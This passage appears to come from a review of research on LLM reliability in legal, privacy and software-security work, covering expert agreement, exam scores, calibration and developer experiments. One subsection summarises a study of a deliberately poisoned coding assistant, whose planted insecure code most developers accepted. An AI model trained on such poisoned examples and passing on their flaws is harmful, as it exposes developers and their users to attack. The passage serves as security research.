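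Court rulings and regulators' decisions are another source of answers, and they carry more authority than a hired expert. In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,462 European cases as examples of data handling that the GDPR prohibits. Lawful handling rarely produces a ruling, so for examples of what the law permits they used 675 privacy policies, mostly on the assumption that large technology companies write these carefully enough to comply. The Uber fine shows that a regulator can still find a large company's data handling unlawful. Cases and policies also read differently, so a model might tell some of them apart by style without any legal reasoning. The EU's AI Act was too new to have produced cases, so Li and colleagues worked through 3,000 combinations of answers in an online compliance checker, had GPT-4o write a short scenario for each, and treated the checker's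 result as the right answer.

In security, a test can sometimes replace opinion. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies, two of which check repairs with an exploit, a working attack on the flaw. If the attack still succeeds after a model has repaired the program, the repair has failed. A blocked attack shows only that the repair stopped that attack, since a variation might still succeed and the repair might have broken something else.

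Most security studies in the review use public records instead. These include severity scores, a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Each has a weakness as an answer key. A flaw may be missing from the list because nobody has noticed the attacks. EPSS is itself a statistical forecast, so a model that agrees with it has matched another prediction rather than a record of actual attacks. One study in the review found that severity judgements vary with the product and the other reports in the same batch. The records may also have been in the models' training data, and Ullah and colleagues point out that randomly splitting data from a single period can't rule this out.

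### How far experts agree

Two experts who answered at random would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two lawyers each rule on 100 licence combinations. Both say "allowed" on 60 and "not allowed" on 20, and they disagree on the other 20, 10 each way, so they agree on 80%. Each lawyer says "allowed" 70 times. If their rulings were unrelated, both would say "allowed" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the combinations and "not allowed" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree by chance on 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

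Kappa can fall while plain agreement rises. Suppose both lawyers say "allowed" on 85 combinations and "not allowed" on 5, and disagree on 10, with the disagreements again split evenly. They agree on 90%, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Most of their agreement comes from the 85 combinations that both allow. Of the 15 that at least one lawyer rejects, they agree on 5.

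Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade replies by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of their questions. The experts' kappa was 0.589, which would mean they agreed on about 79% of the rubric statements if the replies had met half of them. The experts only had to decide whether a reply met each statement in rubrics that other experts had written to be objective. Two lawyers answering a question from scratch might well disagree more often.

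Disagreement between experts limits what accuracy scores can mean. If two lawyers agree on 80% of yes/no questions, a model that matches one of them perfectly will score 80% against the other. A difference of a few points between two models, or between a model and a developer, may then depend on which lawyer wrote the answer key.

#### Agreement among models

Asking several models is much cheaper than asking several lawyers. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sort passages from 123 companies' privacy policies into categories, such as the sale of data or the rights of users in a particular region. The models scored 0.858 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters, which is almost perfect by the usual conventions.

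Brackin nevertheless does not treat the figure as evidence that the labels are right. All three models used the same prompt, which Brackin had repeatedly revised using the same policies, raising the models' agreement on complex policies from about 78% to over 93%. The models had probably also learned from much of the same text, so they could share the same mistakes. Brackin also checked the prompt on 3,726 passages that law students had labelled for an earlier project. Cohen's kappa between the resulting labels and the students' majority view was 0.629. The students sometimes disagreed with each other too, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the category.

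Similarly, a developer who gets the same answer to a legal question from three assistants knows that the answer is reproducible, which rules out a random slip by one model. But all three may have learned the same outdated rule.

#### Users, experts and developers

People who judge an answer may also look at different things. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) studied lifestyle advice that GPT-4o wrote for users of a Dutch diary app for cancer patients and survivors. COACH produces the advice from a user's diary and a database of medical information, and QUORUM is the method for evaluating it.

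Nineteen users rated advice based on their own diaries. On average, they gave it 3.90 out of 5 both for how well it fitted their situation and for how likely they were to follow it. Six cancer information specialists rated the correctness of the general advice in 50 replies at 4.02. Two of the developers then checked 10 replies claim by claim. About 21% of the claims about the diaries did not match the data, and 22% of the general statements went beyond the medical database. The second figure falls to 11% if harmless additions, such as naming nuts and yoghurt as protein-rich foods, are excluded. The developers found no harmful advice.

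High ratings from users and specialists are compatible with errors in about one claim in five. The specialists never saw the diaries, for privacy reasons, so they could not notice false claims about them. The users had the diaries, but the survey asked whether the advice suited them, and advice to rest more can suit a tired person even if it misreports a diary entry. The groups also judged different sets of replies, so the figures do not show how many errors a typical user missed.

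Even the developers had difficulty finding the errors. Their kappa was 0.58 before they discussed their differences. When one judged a claim about a diary accurate, the other agreed 85% of the time, compared with only 48% for claims judged inaccurate. Vague wording caused some of the disagreement, since people can reasonably differ on whether a score is "often" between 3 and 5. The specialists' ratings for correctness also varied, with one averaging 2.75 and another 4.88, although they did not all rate the same replies.

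### What models score on their own

Models do best on multiple-choice exams. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models four sample certification exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, covering US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance. The models had no reference material. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 340 of 369 questions correctly (92.1%) and GPT-5 answered 337 (91.3%). The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, answered 65.3% correctly. The association keeps its scoring formula secret, but a candidate who answers 85% correctly should pass.

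The averages conceal some weak areas. No model got more than 11 of the 14 questions on US state privacy laws right, or more than 6 of the 11 on emerging technologies. The legal exam covers the United States, so it is poor evidence about questions on the GDPR, for which the association has a separate European certificate. Witherspoon and colleagues leave that one for later work. (Their prompt lists the GDPR among US privacy laws, which does not seem to have done the models much harm.)

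Models do much worse when they have to write the answer themselves. On all the questions in PRBench, the best score was 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On a harder subset, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro in the lead. These scores are the share of available points earned, not the share of replies that were right. The subset is hard by design, because Akyürek and colleagues selected the questions on which the tested models had done worst. Web search did not reliably improve scores. It raised the legal score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.352 to 0.398, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255.

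#### A test of knowledge and a written judgment

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast within a single exam. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it take a 50-question knowledge test and then write a judgment in an invented case. To pass, the judgment must score at least 50 of 100 points and contain no fundamental errors. The researchers entered three models in the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. They did not know the questions in advance, kept to the official time limits and submitted whatever the models produced. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a collection of statutes and earlier rulings.

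The official examining committee marked the judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, together with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, to test whether a model could do the committee's job.

| Model | Knowledge test | Judgment, marked by the committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30/100 | 90/100 |
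| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 70% | 8/100 | 85/100 |

Claude's 40% is partly a matter of speed. It answered only 30 questions within the hour and got 20 of them right.

All three models failed the written part, and the committee gave each a zero for its use of legal provisions. Claude reached a largely correct decision but supported it with contradictory reasoning and articles of law that do not exist. Scoring only the decision would have missed these errors. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that was not in the case, but its text read so much like a professional ruling that even the committee thought it was sound at first. Developers asking about the law would usually be unable to check beyond that first impression.

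GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, and hardly distinguished the best from the worst. This seems to contradict Akyürek and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts (average kappa 0.603) about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The difference may lie in the task, since o4-mini decided whether a reply met one narrow criterion at a time, while GPT-4o judged the quality of legal reasoning under broad headings. It may also lie in the models themselves. A model can apparently apply an expert's checklist better than it can replace the expert's judgement, though the evidence here is only two studies.

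Karp and colleagues also show that a score can fall on new questions. They compared several ways of searching the law on questions from past exams and chose the most elaborate, with which GPT-4.1 scored 88.4%. On the new exam, GPT-4.1 scored 74% with the same method, only two points more than with no search. The committee told the team that the new questions differed in difficulty, which may explain part of the drop. The team had also refined its method on the old questions, so the 88.4% was probably inflated.

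The gap between knowing the law and applying it appears outside Poland too. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Brazilian bar exam, in which models passed the multiple-choice stage but then wrote legal documents that specialists judged incomplete or procedurally wrong.

#### Licences and security risks

The available scores on licences, the question closest to a developer's daily work, are old. Tan and colleagues compared models' answers with their lawyers' labels on whether a dataset licence allows commercial use. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, GPT-4 matched the lawyers on 18.06% of licences, Llama 2 on 40.28% and Qwen 1.5 on 59.72%. LicenseGPT, a small legal model that the researchers trained further on the lawyers' labels, reached 64.30%.

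GPT-4's 18% is strange, because choosing among the three labels at random would match about a third of the lawyers' answers. GPT-4's answers were also the closest to the lawyers' in wording, with a similarity score of 94.80%. Tan and colleagues conclude that general models can produce text that resembles an expert's but reaches a different conclusion. Alternatively, the scoring, which three of the researchers did by hand, may have penalised GPT-4's way of answering. In the one example they print, GPT-4 correctly replied that a non-commercial licence prohibits commercial use. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 and no evidence about current models. The high similarity score is more useful, because it shows why researchers should not use similar wording to measure correctness.

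Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, tested five somewhat newer models, including ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and 50 human participants read a business partner's answers to 18 questions about its security and rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94, and the participants' averaged 3.60. The models mostly agreed with people about which answers were more worrying (the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.81), but rated nearly all of them lower.

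Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but this follows only if the human average is correct, which the study doesn't establish. The partner was fictional, so nobody could check whether it later suffered a breach. The researchers also wrote mostly reassuring answers for it, saying that it encrypts its logs, tests its defences and trains its staff every year, so a low rating might be reasonable. The paper calls its 50 participants experts, but three were interns and only 21 worked in information security. Their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 on the ten-point scale.

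The models' answers were furthest from those of the most experienced participants, which does favour the researchers' reading. Senior and specialist participants gave an average of 3.87, and the others 3.12. If a company used these models to screen its suppliers, they would probably flag fewer concerns than its senior staff would. Only a record of later incidents could show whether the models would miss real dangers.

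#### How old the scores are

All of these models have successors. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet came out in the first half of 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Akyürek and colleagues found that more recent models did consistently better on their questions, so a model from late 2026 would probably beat these scores, perhaps by a wide margin. The scores show which kinds of question were harder for models in 2025, but they don't measure the error rate of the assistant a developer uses today.

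For the most recent overview, which concerns security, Ullah and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2026. They found that models' reported accuracy was highest when there were few labels to choose from, and that models' advantage over older methods varied from one period to another. They recommend that analysts use models to gather evidence but score and rank flaws themselves. The 23 studies they reviewed date from 2024 to 2026, so the findings rest partly on models that developers no longer use.

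### Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

Developers could still safely rely on an imperfect model if its stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. Researchers test this by asking for a confidence level with each answer, grouping the answers by confidence and calculating each group's accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. It gets 35 of the first group right (70%) and 30 of the second (60%). The model is well calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident by 20 points at 90%, an average gap of 10 points. A developer who knew this could read "90%" as "70%", but this would be little help in deciding which answers to check, because the two groups differ by only 10 points in accuracy.

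For code, running tests can show which answers were right. For specialist questions, measured accuracy depends on an expert answer key, which can contain errors. If the key is wrong on one question in ten, a model that answers every question correctly with 99% confidence will be scored as right only 90% of the time, and so will look overconfident. Security research uses public records of flaws, some of which a model may have learned about in training. Its confidence may be justified for those old flaws but not for one reported last week.

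The specialist tests described above mostly recorded answers without a confidence level. Witherspoon and colleagues, for instance, told models to choose the best option even if several seemed partly correct, and to reply with one letter and a short explanation. A model would have given the same kind of reply whether it was almost certain or guessing. The 92.1% score therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have identified its 29 mistakes.

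Most of the indirect evidence suggests that a model's reply is a poor guide to its own reliability. Tan and colleagues instructed models to acknowledge uncertainty, and counted how often a reply gave no specific judgement or fell back on a stock answer. GPT-4 gave such replies in 3.4% of cases, although by their scoring it disagreed with the lawyers in 82%. The judgments in the Polish exam were equally poor guides, since Claude cited nonexistent articles in the same grammatical, formally correct prose as real ones.

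Akyürek and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because one category in their rubrics covers how a reply handles uncertainty. GPT-5 scored highest of the leading models on this category in both law and finance, so it was better than the others at mentioning the doubts an expert wanted to see, such as which country's law applies. The scores don't measure how often GPT-5 was right when it expressed no doubt.

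Developers can also gauge a model's confidence by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If the answer changes, the model's confidence was probably low, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times in separate conversations and found its ratings consistent. Yet on the same 18 answers, ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 1.50, so they could not both have been right about the level of risk.

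## Controlled experiments with programmers

A model's score alone doesn't show how its errors affect software, because a developer may catch an error, miss it or add another. In controlled experiments, researchers therefore give programmers the same task with and without an assistant, and reviewers then look for faults in the finished code. This design suits security because a reviewer can point to the faulty line, whereas a misread licence may leave no trace in the program.

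### The first experiments

The earliest results conflict, and they come from models that developers stopped using years ago. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 people an assistant built on a version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, while 14 others worked without one. Both groups could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. They wrote short functions, such as ones to encrypt a string, add a student to a database or restrict a program to one folder. The researchers scored five tasks and dropped a sixth because its wording was too vague.

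The assisted group gave insecure answers more often than the control group on four of the five tasks. About half of the assisted group used an unsafe method to encrypt the string, compared with a fifth of the control group. On the database task, 36% of the assisted group left the program open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a program's input, compared with 7% of the control group (one person out of 14).

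The assisted participants were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rewording their requests tended to write more secure code. This doesn't prove that distrust helped them, since people who know more about security may be more suspicious of an assistant.

Two other experiments from this period, both summarised in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), found less security risk. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. Codex helped them write working code and increased serious security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two C tasks, a sign-in function and a more complex one that processed transactions. Participants with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant,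 wrote more secure code on the harder task and did no better or worse on the easier one.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the conflict. To encrypt a string, a programmer has to know which ciphers are safe, and a single bad suggestion can make the result insecure. Faults in a linked list are more often memory-handling mistakes, which programmers also make without an assistant. Perry and colleagues note that the assistant had only mixed effects on their own C task, which fits Sandoval's result.

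Sandoval's students also used a less powerful version of Codex with fixed settings, while Perry's participants used a stronger one and could adjust how varied its suggestions were. The stronger version accompanied the greater harm, which does not fit a simple rule that stronger models make people safer.

Results can also depend on how the code is scored. Suppose one student working alone finishes five functions with five bugs in total, and another using an assistant finishes ten functions with eight bugs. The assisted program has more bugs, but fewer per function (0.8 instead of 1). A reviewer who grades whole programs would call both insecure and find no difference. Perry and colleagues graded each answer as secure, partially secure or insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs.

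With samples this small, chance may account for some of the disagreement too.

### Assistants that give a chosen wrong answer

In those experiments, participants wrote their own requests and received different suggestions, so a secure result could mean that someone had caught an error or had never been shown one. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by manipulating the assistant to give insecure advice. For *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores users' passwords. In three of the four conditions, an assistant resembling ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure hash function.

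MD5 is a hash function, which turns a password into a fixed-length string and is impractical to reverse. A website stores the string instead of the password. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who steals the strings can still hash likely passwords one by one and look for a match.

MD5 is a poor choice for storing passwords because it is fast. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56516* (2024), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute about a program that used MD5 for this purpose, warns that modern hardware can easily crack it. Functions designed for passwords, such as bcrypt, repeat the calculation many times to slow down every guess. A secure system also adds a *salt*, a random string that differs for each user, so that a thief has to attack each password separately. Logging in works just as well with MD5, so the developer's own tests will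 not reveal the mistake.

Naiakshina and colleagues tried three ways of protecting developers from the bad advice: prompts to think about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official guidelines on password storage from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and NIST, the US standards agency. All three made developers more aware of security. Still, 32% of those warned about insecure AI suggestions accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and often said they were confident.

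The design makes over-reliance easy to identify, because no competent expert would defend using MD5 to hash passwords. But a developer who uses MD5 after the assistant recommends it may have intended to use it anyway. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), published before ChatGPT was released, only a third of the developers hashed the passwords. Half of those chose an unsuitable function, in some cases MD5.

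If the assistant in an experiment is always wrong about the point under test, the experiment also can't distinguish good judgement from blanket distrust. A developer who ignores every suggestion will avoid MD5 as reliably as one who recognises the problem. In ordinary work, the first developer would also reject many good answers. If a warning lowers acceptance in such an experiment, it may have taught people to spot bad advice, or only to accept less advice of any kind.

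#### A poisoned assistant

An attacker could cause the same problem deliberately by planting insecure examples in the code a model learns from. This is called *poisoning*. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Oh and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on 30 professional developers. Some used a poisoned assistant that wrote code on request, as ChatGPT does, some used a poisoned tool that completed lines as they typed, and the rest used no tool. The three tasks covered encryption, a database query and a network lookup.

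Developers who asked the assistant for code produced vulnerable programs in 70% to 100% of cases and accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90%. Those with the completion tool did better. Yet Jost and colleagues report that participants said they trusted completion tools more than tools that generate code, so their stated trust would have been a poor guide to the code they accepted.

These acceptance rates are much higher than the 32% in the MD5 experiment, but the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a warning because the tasks, developers and errors were all different.

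### Asking for security

In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) returned to password storage with real assistants. They randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups of 20 and asked them all to build a registration feature in Java. One group got no special instructions. The second had to use an AI tool of their choice, the third had to store the passwords securely, and the fourth had to do both. All participants could use the internet freely, and ChatGPT was by far the most popular assistant. The researchers sent back any solution that stored passwords in plain text and asked for a secure version.

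The researchers sent back 32 of the 40 first submissions from developers who had not been told to store passwords securely, but only 9 of the 40 from those who had. Telling developers to use AI without mentioning security brought no improvement. That group averaged 0.3 out of 7 on the researchers' security scale, compared with 1.3 for the group without instructions.

The paper's participant-by-participant results also allow a comparison between those who used AI and those who did not:

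| First submissions with plain-text passwords | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to store passwords securely | 17 of 22 | 15 of 18 |
| Told to store passwords securely | 2 of 24 | 7 of 16 |

The bottom row seems to show an advantage for AI. Yardim and colleagues found a significant difference within the group that received both instructions, and conclude that assistants improve security when developers have suitable guidance. However, although the researchers assigned the instructions at random, developers decided for themselves whether to use AI, even when told to. Seven people in that group did not use it, and six of them submitted plain text. They may have paid little attention to either instruction. Yardim and colleagues respond that three of the six believed their solution was secure, which makes inattention a less likely explanation for those three.

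Yardim and colleagues also credit AI with part of the improvement over a similar experiment from before ChatGPT. The results from the group without instructions give this claim little support, because three of the four members who stored passwords securely on the first attempt had not used AI.

Of the 13 people who used AI as told and had also been told to store passwords securely, four still stored them insecurely. Three used SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash function, without a salt, and the fourth used MD5. The finished code does not show whether the assistant proposed these functions or the developers asked for them.

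Some developers could not recognise the problem even after the researchers pointed it out. Six of the 41 developers whose work was returned declined to change it. Three of the six were sure the passwords were "encrypted", although they had only used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

### With Gemini and without

In the largest of these experiments, Jost and colleagues recruited 159 freelance developers and divided them equally between the free version of Google's assistant Gemini, the paid version and no AI. The developers built part of a Python web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. Each working solution earned one point for each of five common faults it avoided.

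Besides insecure password storage and SQL injection, the faults included two that left the code open to attacks through the browser. In *cross-site scripting*, text that an attacker enters on a page runs as code in another visitor's browser. In *cross-site request forgery*, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The fifth fault was failing to check that input had the right form.

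| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of their security (out of 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

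The differences between the average scores were not statistically significant. The comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065), so the experiment is only weak evidence that Gemini made no difference. The individual faults are more informative than the averages. Developers with Gemini stored passwords insecurely about half as often as those without it, but nearly everyone in all three groups left the application open to request forgery, and only four developers mentioned taking any measures against it. People are unlikely to ask an assistant about a danger they have never heard of, and these results suggest that Gemini seldom alerted developers to it effectively.

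Exclusions weaken the comparison. Jost and colleagues scored only working solutions, which removed 12 of the 53 developers with free Gemini, 6 of those without AI and 3 of those with paid Gemini. If the excluded developers were weaker programmers on average, free Gemini's score makes it look better than it is. The researchers had already excluded 30 people for breaking the rules about which tools to use.

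#### Confidence with and without an assistant

Developers in all three groups rated the security of their work above 5 out of 7, but their solutions avoided about 40% of faults. The group without AI was almost as confident as the others, so assistants can't be the only source of overconfidence. Perry and colleagues had found that assistants raised confidence, but the difference here was only about a quarter of a point.

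Participants trusted the two versions of Gemini about equally to write secure code (4.20 out of 7 for the free version and 4.06 for the paid one). Forty-one said they trusted suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources. One developer, however, trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

#### Whether experience protects developers

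Developers with more programming experience wrote somewhat safer code. The correlation was 0.2, so years of experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. After allowing for other factors, Jost and colleagues estimate that about five more years of experience raise the odds of avoiding a fault by either 43% (in the paper's text) or 23% (in a table).

Developers who reported experience in security did no better than those who reported none, averaging 1.95 against 2.20. Among users of paid Gemini, the gap was wider, at 2.00 against 2.68. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and "experience" could mean anything from a single course to a job in the field. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with some training may be overconfident, while those without it may rely more on Gemini or ask it more directly about security.

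In the coding sessions reported in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), professional engineers' level of experience did not reliably predict how secure their work was. *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues rather than an experiment, describes the risk from insecure AI code as greatest among less experienced developers. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. A company would be unwise to skip a security review because a senior developer had accepted the assistant's code.

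### More working code with the same faults

Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers each complete one Java task with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to build the sign-in part of a program that counts a user's unread Gmail messages. The sign-in had to use OAuth, which lets a program access an account without being given the password. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot.

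Copilot helped developers get the programs working. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Those with Copilot were also much faster.

None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, nobody checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker could impersonate that server. In the Gmail task, everyone left out the same three protections. Two reviewers independently checked the code against a fixed list of faults and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.97).

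Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot did not add security risk in their setting. That is right for each working program, but Copilot also doubled the share of developers who got the Gmail program to work. Every working version had security faults, so Copilot left more developers with code that could expose someone's inbox.

The experiment also could not have detected a moderate improvement in fully secure solutions, because neither group produced any. The groups could differ only in individual faults. Eighteen developers with Copilot and 19 without it failed to require a modern version of the connection protocol, and one with Copilot and two without it accepted any certificate.

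#### What the developers did not ask

Few participants realised that anything was wrong. They disagreed that they had solved the task securely for 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

The developers knew that reviewers would assess security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, and it produced code that accepted every certificate. It corrected the fault when the developer asked it to double-check. The other asked for a security review once the Gmail program worked. Copilot recommended encrypting stored credentials, but the developer finished the task without acting on the advice, an instance of under-reliance.

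Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%. It never mentioned the three protections missing from the Gmail program. Asking for a review would have removed some faults, but a developer would have been wrong to treat the reply as a complete list of them.

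GPT-4o and the assistants in the other experiments are now old models. A current one may include more of these protections without a reminder. Developers who accept its code without reading it would then have safer programs, but they would still be exposed to any remaining errors.

### Hidden security tests

Reviewers need time and can overlook faults, so researchers would like to test security automatically. But programmers and models can pass a test without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose a program should open only the files in one folder, but an attacker can reach files outside it by putting "../" in a file name. If a developer blocks only names that start with "../", the program will pass a test that tries such a name, but an attacker can still put "../" in the middle of a name.

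In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) define a *fake fix* as a repair that passes the visible functional tests but leaves the program vulnerable. To detect such repairs, they wrote hidden security tests, called Ghost Tests, for real flaws from open-source projects. Participants can see some ordinary tests and security tests and run them as often as they like. The hidden tests cover other forms of the attack and run once, after the final submission. The researchers first confirm that a correct repair passes the hidden tests and that the original program fails them. However, the hidden tests can catch only the attacks that the researchers thought of.

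The researchers expected assistants to speed up repairs but produce more fake fixes. In a pilot, eight doctoral students each repaired two programs by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes for each program.

| | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
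| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both fake fixes came from manual repairs, which goes against the hypothesis, but two is a small number. If they had fallen among the 32 submissions at random, both would have come from manual repairs about 24% of the time. The pilot also favoured the assistant by offering participants a ready-made request that mentioned fixing security bugs. Yardim and colleagues' results suggest that such a reminder can matter a great deal. Biolo and colleagues will remove it from the scored tasks in the main study. They plan to recruit 60 freelancers and allow 30 minutes for each repair.

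The students said they knew little about the databases and flaws involved and trusted the assistant's output without much checking. They still submitted no fake fixes with its help. A secure result does not prove that people relied on an assistant carefully, because accepting answers uncritically may do no harm if the answers happen to be good.

### The missing unaided answer

All of these experiments assess what people produced, but none records what each person would have done with the same problem alone. Nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR without that unaided answer. A control group shows only how often people fail on average without assistance, so it cannot identify which of the assisted developers would have failed alone.

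The password results from the Gemini experiment illustrate the problem. About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those with Gemini. Imagine 100 developers who would show exactly these rates. Alone, 40 of them would get it wrong, and with Gemini 19 would. Let *x* be the number whom Gemini turns from wrong to right and *y* the number whom it turns from right to wrong. Then

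40 − *x* + *y* = 19, so *x* − *y* = 21

At one extreme, Gemini helps 21 developers succeed who would have failed without it, and misleads none. At the other, it helps all 40 who would have failed, but misleads 19 who would have succeeded. Both produce the same result in the experiment, but the second would raise serious doubts about developers' ability to stick to a correct answer. Knowing *x* and *y* would still not be enough to calculate RAIR and RSR, which also require a record of what Gemini suggested to each person.

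Jost and colleagues asked the developers how many of Gemini's suggestions they had adopted. The average estimate was about 57% for both versions. This measure is much like an agreement rate.

Two participants in the study happened to describe disagreeing with Gemini. One replaced Gemini's method of inserting values into a database query with the one they expected, then discovered that Gemini had been right. Another, who already knew about password storage and tested the code at each step, noticed that Gemini's first answers stored passwords in plain text. Systematic records of when developers reject correct answers or catch wrong ones would be more useful than another overall security score.

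When researchers manipulate the assistant, they know exactly what it recommended, which is part of the missing information. But if it gives only wrong answers on the point they are studying, participants have no right answers to adopt, so RAIR is undefined. To calculate RSR, researchers would still need to know which participants would have avoided MD5 on their own. Having each person work with and without AI, as Mousavi and Biolo did, does not show this, because the two conditions use different tasks. The tasks have to differ because participants would remember their first attempt.

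Asking developers beforehand how they would store a password might spoil the experiment by alerting them to security. Yardim and colleagues had this problem in a pilot for a separate study of students, when a participant opened the final questionnaire early and learned from it that security mattered. In their main experiment, one sentence about secure storage cut the number of plain-text submissions from 32 to 9, so a question on the same subject could easily have a similar effect.

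Researchers could get round this by asking the question some weeks before the task, hidden among many others about building a website. They could also watch people work. Perry and colleagues reviewed screen recordings and noted whether each mistake involved the assistant, the internet or the participant's own work. A recording can show whether someone had started on a correct solution before the assistant offered a worse one, though not what they would have written without help.

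## Observed sessions and assistants in everyday use

Unlike the programming experiments, the privacy study by Horstmann and colleagues recorded what developers could do without help. Its 30 software professionals began with their own knowledge before turning to other sources, so the researchers could see what each source added. Participants also thought aloud, which revealed some of the steps between reading an answer and acting on it.

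### Looking for privacy problems in a fitness app

The participants read a description of an app that records workouts and, optionally, health data such as blood pressure. The company uses the data to recommend training and products and to show personalised ads. It stores the data on Amazon's servers and offers the app worldwide.

Horstmann and colleagues worked with a legal scholar who had spent five years as a data protection lawyer to identify ten problems that could violate the GDPR if left unaddressed. The company collects more data than it needs, sets no time limit for keeping it, shares users' locations, passes data to the hosting company, processes it for ads, profiles users and transfers data outside the EU. It also reuses data for three new purposes (recommendations, app improvement and advertising). The researchers matched these problems with possible remedies, such as asking for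 consent or storing the data in the EU. This list served as the expert ground truth and, like the rulings in the licensing survey, relies on one lawyer's reading.

Participants first relied on their own knowledge. Half then used the web followed by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and the other half used ChatGPT before the web. They had ten minutes with each source and used a document to record the problems and remedies they found.

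| Source | Average new entries | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 5.23 | 5 | 10 |
| Web | 1.8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 9.87 | 4.5 | 74 |

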